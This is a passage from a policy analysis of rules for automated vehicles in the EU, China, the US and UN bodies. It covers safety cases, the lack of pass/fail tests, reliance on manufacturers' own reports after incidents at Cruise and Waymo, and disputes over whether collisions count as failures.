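The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the European Union's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Like the UN approach, they require a safety management system and reports once vehicles are in service. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026, three months before the UN vote, through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

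China turned the shared principles into more specific rules. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 systems as well as Level 4 systems, which do not need a user ready to take over. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the user of a Level 3 system does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes stopping at the roadside unsafe. The user can reactivate the system only after restarting the powertrain.

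An authority can test such rules more easily than a general duty to be careful. But Cruise's taxi was also trying to stop out of the way of traffic when it dragged a woman. The Chinese standard requires the manoeuvre to minimise safety risks as well, so a manufacturer should not apply the preference for stopping at the roadside when somebody may be under the car.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly after release, through recalls and investigations, such as its query into whether Waymo's school-bus recall worked. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, which a safety case is not, and the Alliance says NHTSA has no legal authority to approve one before release. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the GTR's text, although the draft may influence what American regulators expect.

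NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027 on topics including safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. It has also asked to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three years, in a version that it says reduces the burden on companies and focuses on safety-critical information.

### Judgement without a pass mark

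The rules contain few pass/fail tests. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring. Consumer Reports argues that comparison with a competent and careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. The Alliance supports the GTR overall but shares this complaint, and it also notes that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are sufficient.

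One reply is that a fixed list of tests would not suit an open environment. A list written in 2020 would probably have left out traffic breaks, and manufacturers would have concentrated on the situations it contained. In its February comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). Proposed guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the human comparison, without presuming that any one method is better (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

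This reply justifies the lack of a complete list of tests, but not the lack of any figure for acceptable risk. Two authorities could accept different levels of risk, and mutual recognition would oblige other countries to accept the approval of the more lenient one, so manufacturers would have a reason to apply there. The Alliance claims that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth envisaged in the GTR. It opposes review before release, so it has an interest in saying this. If it is right, though, the first approvals will depend heavily on the manufacturers' own reasoning.

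Shared guidance could reduce these differences. The drafters want the World Forum to adopt a document in March 2027 that explains each requirement. They also have to correct inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements that have no matching assessment and assessments that have no matching requirement.

### Relying on the company's own account

Authorities depend on manufacturers for most of their information before and after release. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a self-attestation that nobody reviews, and calls for independent assessment. It also wants reports to include mileage, whether the car was outside its ODD and whether a remote worker was involved.

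The regulation's audits, confirmatory tests and data recorder provide some protection because they would make a false account riskier for the company, but an official has to know that there is something to check. Cruise's incomplete disclosure delayed California's response even though the company had video of the whole event. An authority could rely less on the company by collecting evidence from sources with no stake in the product, such as the recordings from Austin's school buses.

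Separate reporting channels also help when the company misunderstands an event. Japan has pointed out that the causes of an accident are hard to trace if a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. A manufacturer of such a system could report honestly and promptly without being able to explain why its car hit someone. The authority might then have to restrict the cars based on their behaviour alone, as it could after a cluster of unexplained late stops.

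### When a collision is not a failure

In April 2026, China objected to an entry in the draft guidance that gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), China argued that other road users cause some collisions and that others are unavoidable, such as when a person suddenly steps out from behind an obstacle. The Alliance similarly considers it impossible to guarantee compliance with the rule that the system must not cause collisions, given the limits of sensors and stopping distances.

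China is right that a collision should not automatically count as a failure. If another driver runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi has not failed to meet any requirement. Calling every collision a failure would also make the category useless for finding real defects. Under a companion proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, companies would still have to report collisions as critical occurrences, which addresses the worry that they would hide them.

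The authority still needs enough data to reach its own conclusion about the cause. If Cruise had blamed its whole crash on the driver who first hit the woman, its report would have hidden the failure of the taxi's fallback. Manufacturers should describe each stage of a collision separately, including what the car did after it first stopped.

The companion proposal would remove another example of a failure, where remote staff depart from the procedure in the safety case, on the grounds that the performance requirements do not cover such departures. This change is harder to defend. In January 2026, a remote worker's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus illegally. That violation would probably still be reportable, but a wrong answer that caused no violation might not be, even though it would reveal the same weakness.

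A second phase of drafting begins with a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and should produce proposals by January 2029. One of its subjects is remote support. Britain has suggested considering new requirements for how a car performs when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars at San Francisco's dark traffic signals in December 2025. The drafters also plan to examine collisions that result from where the driving system stops the car.
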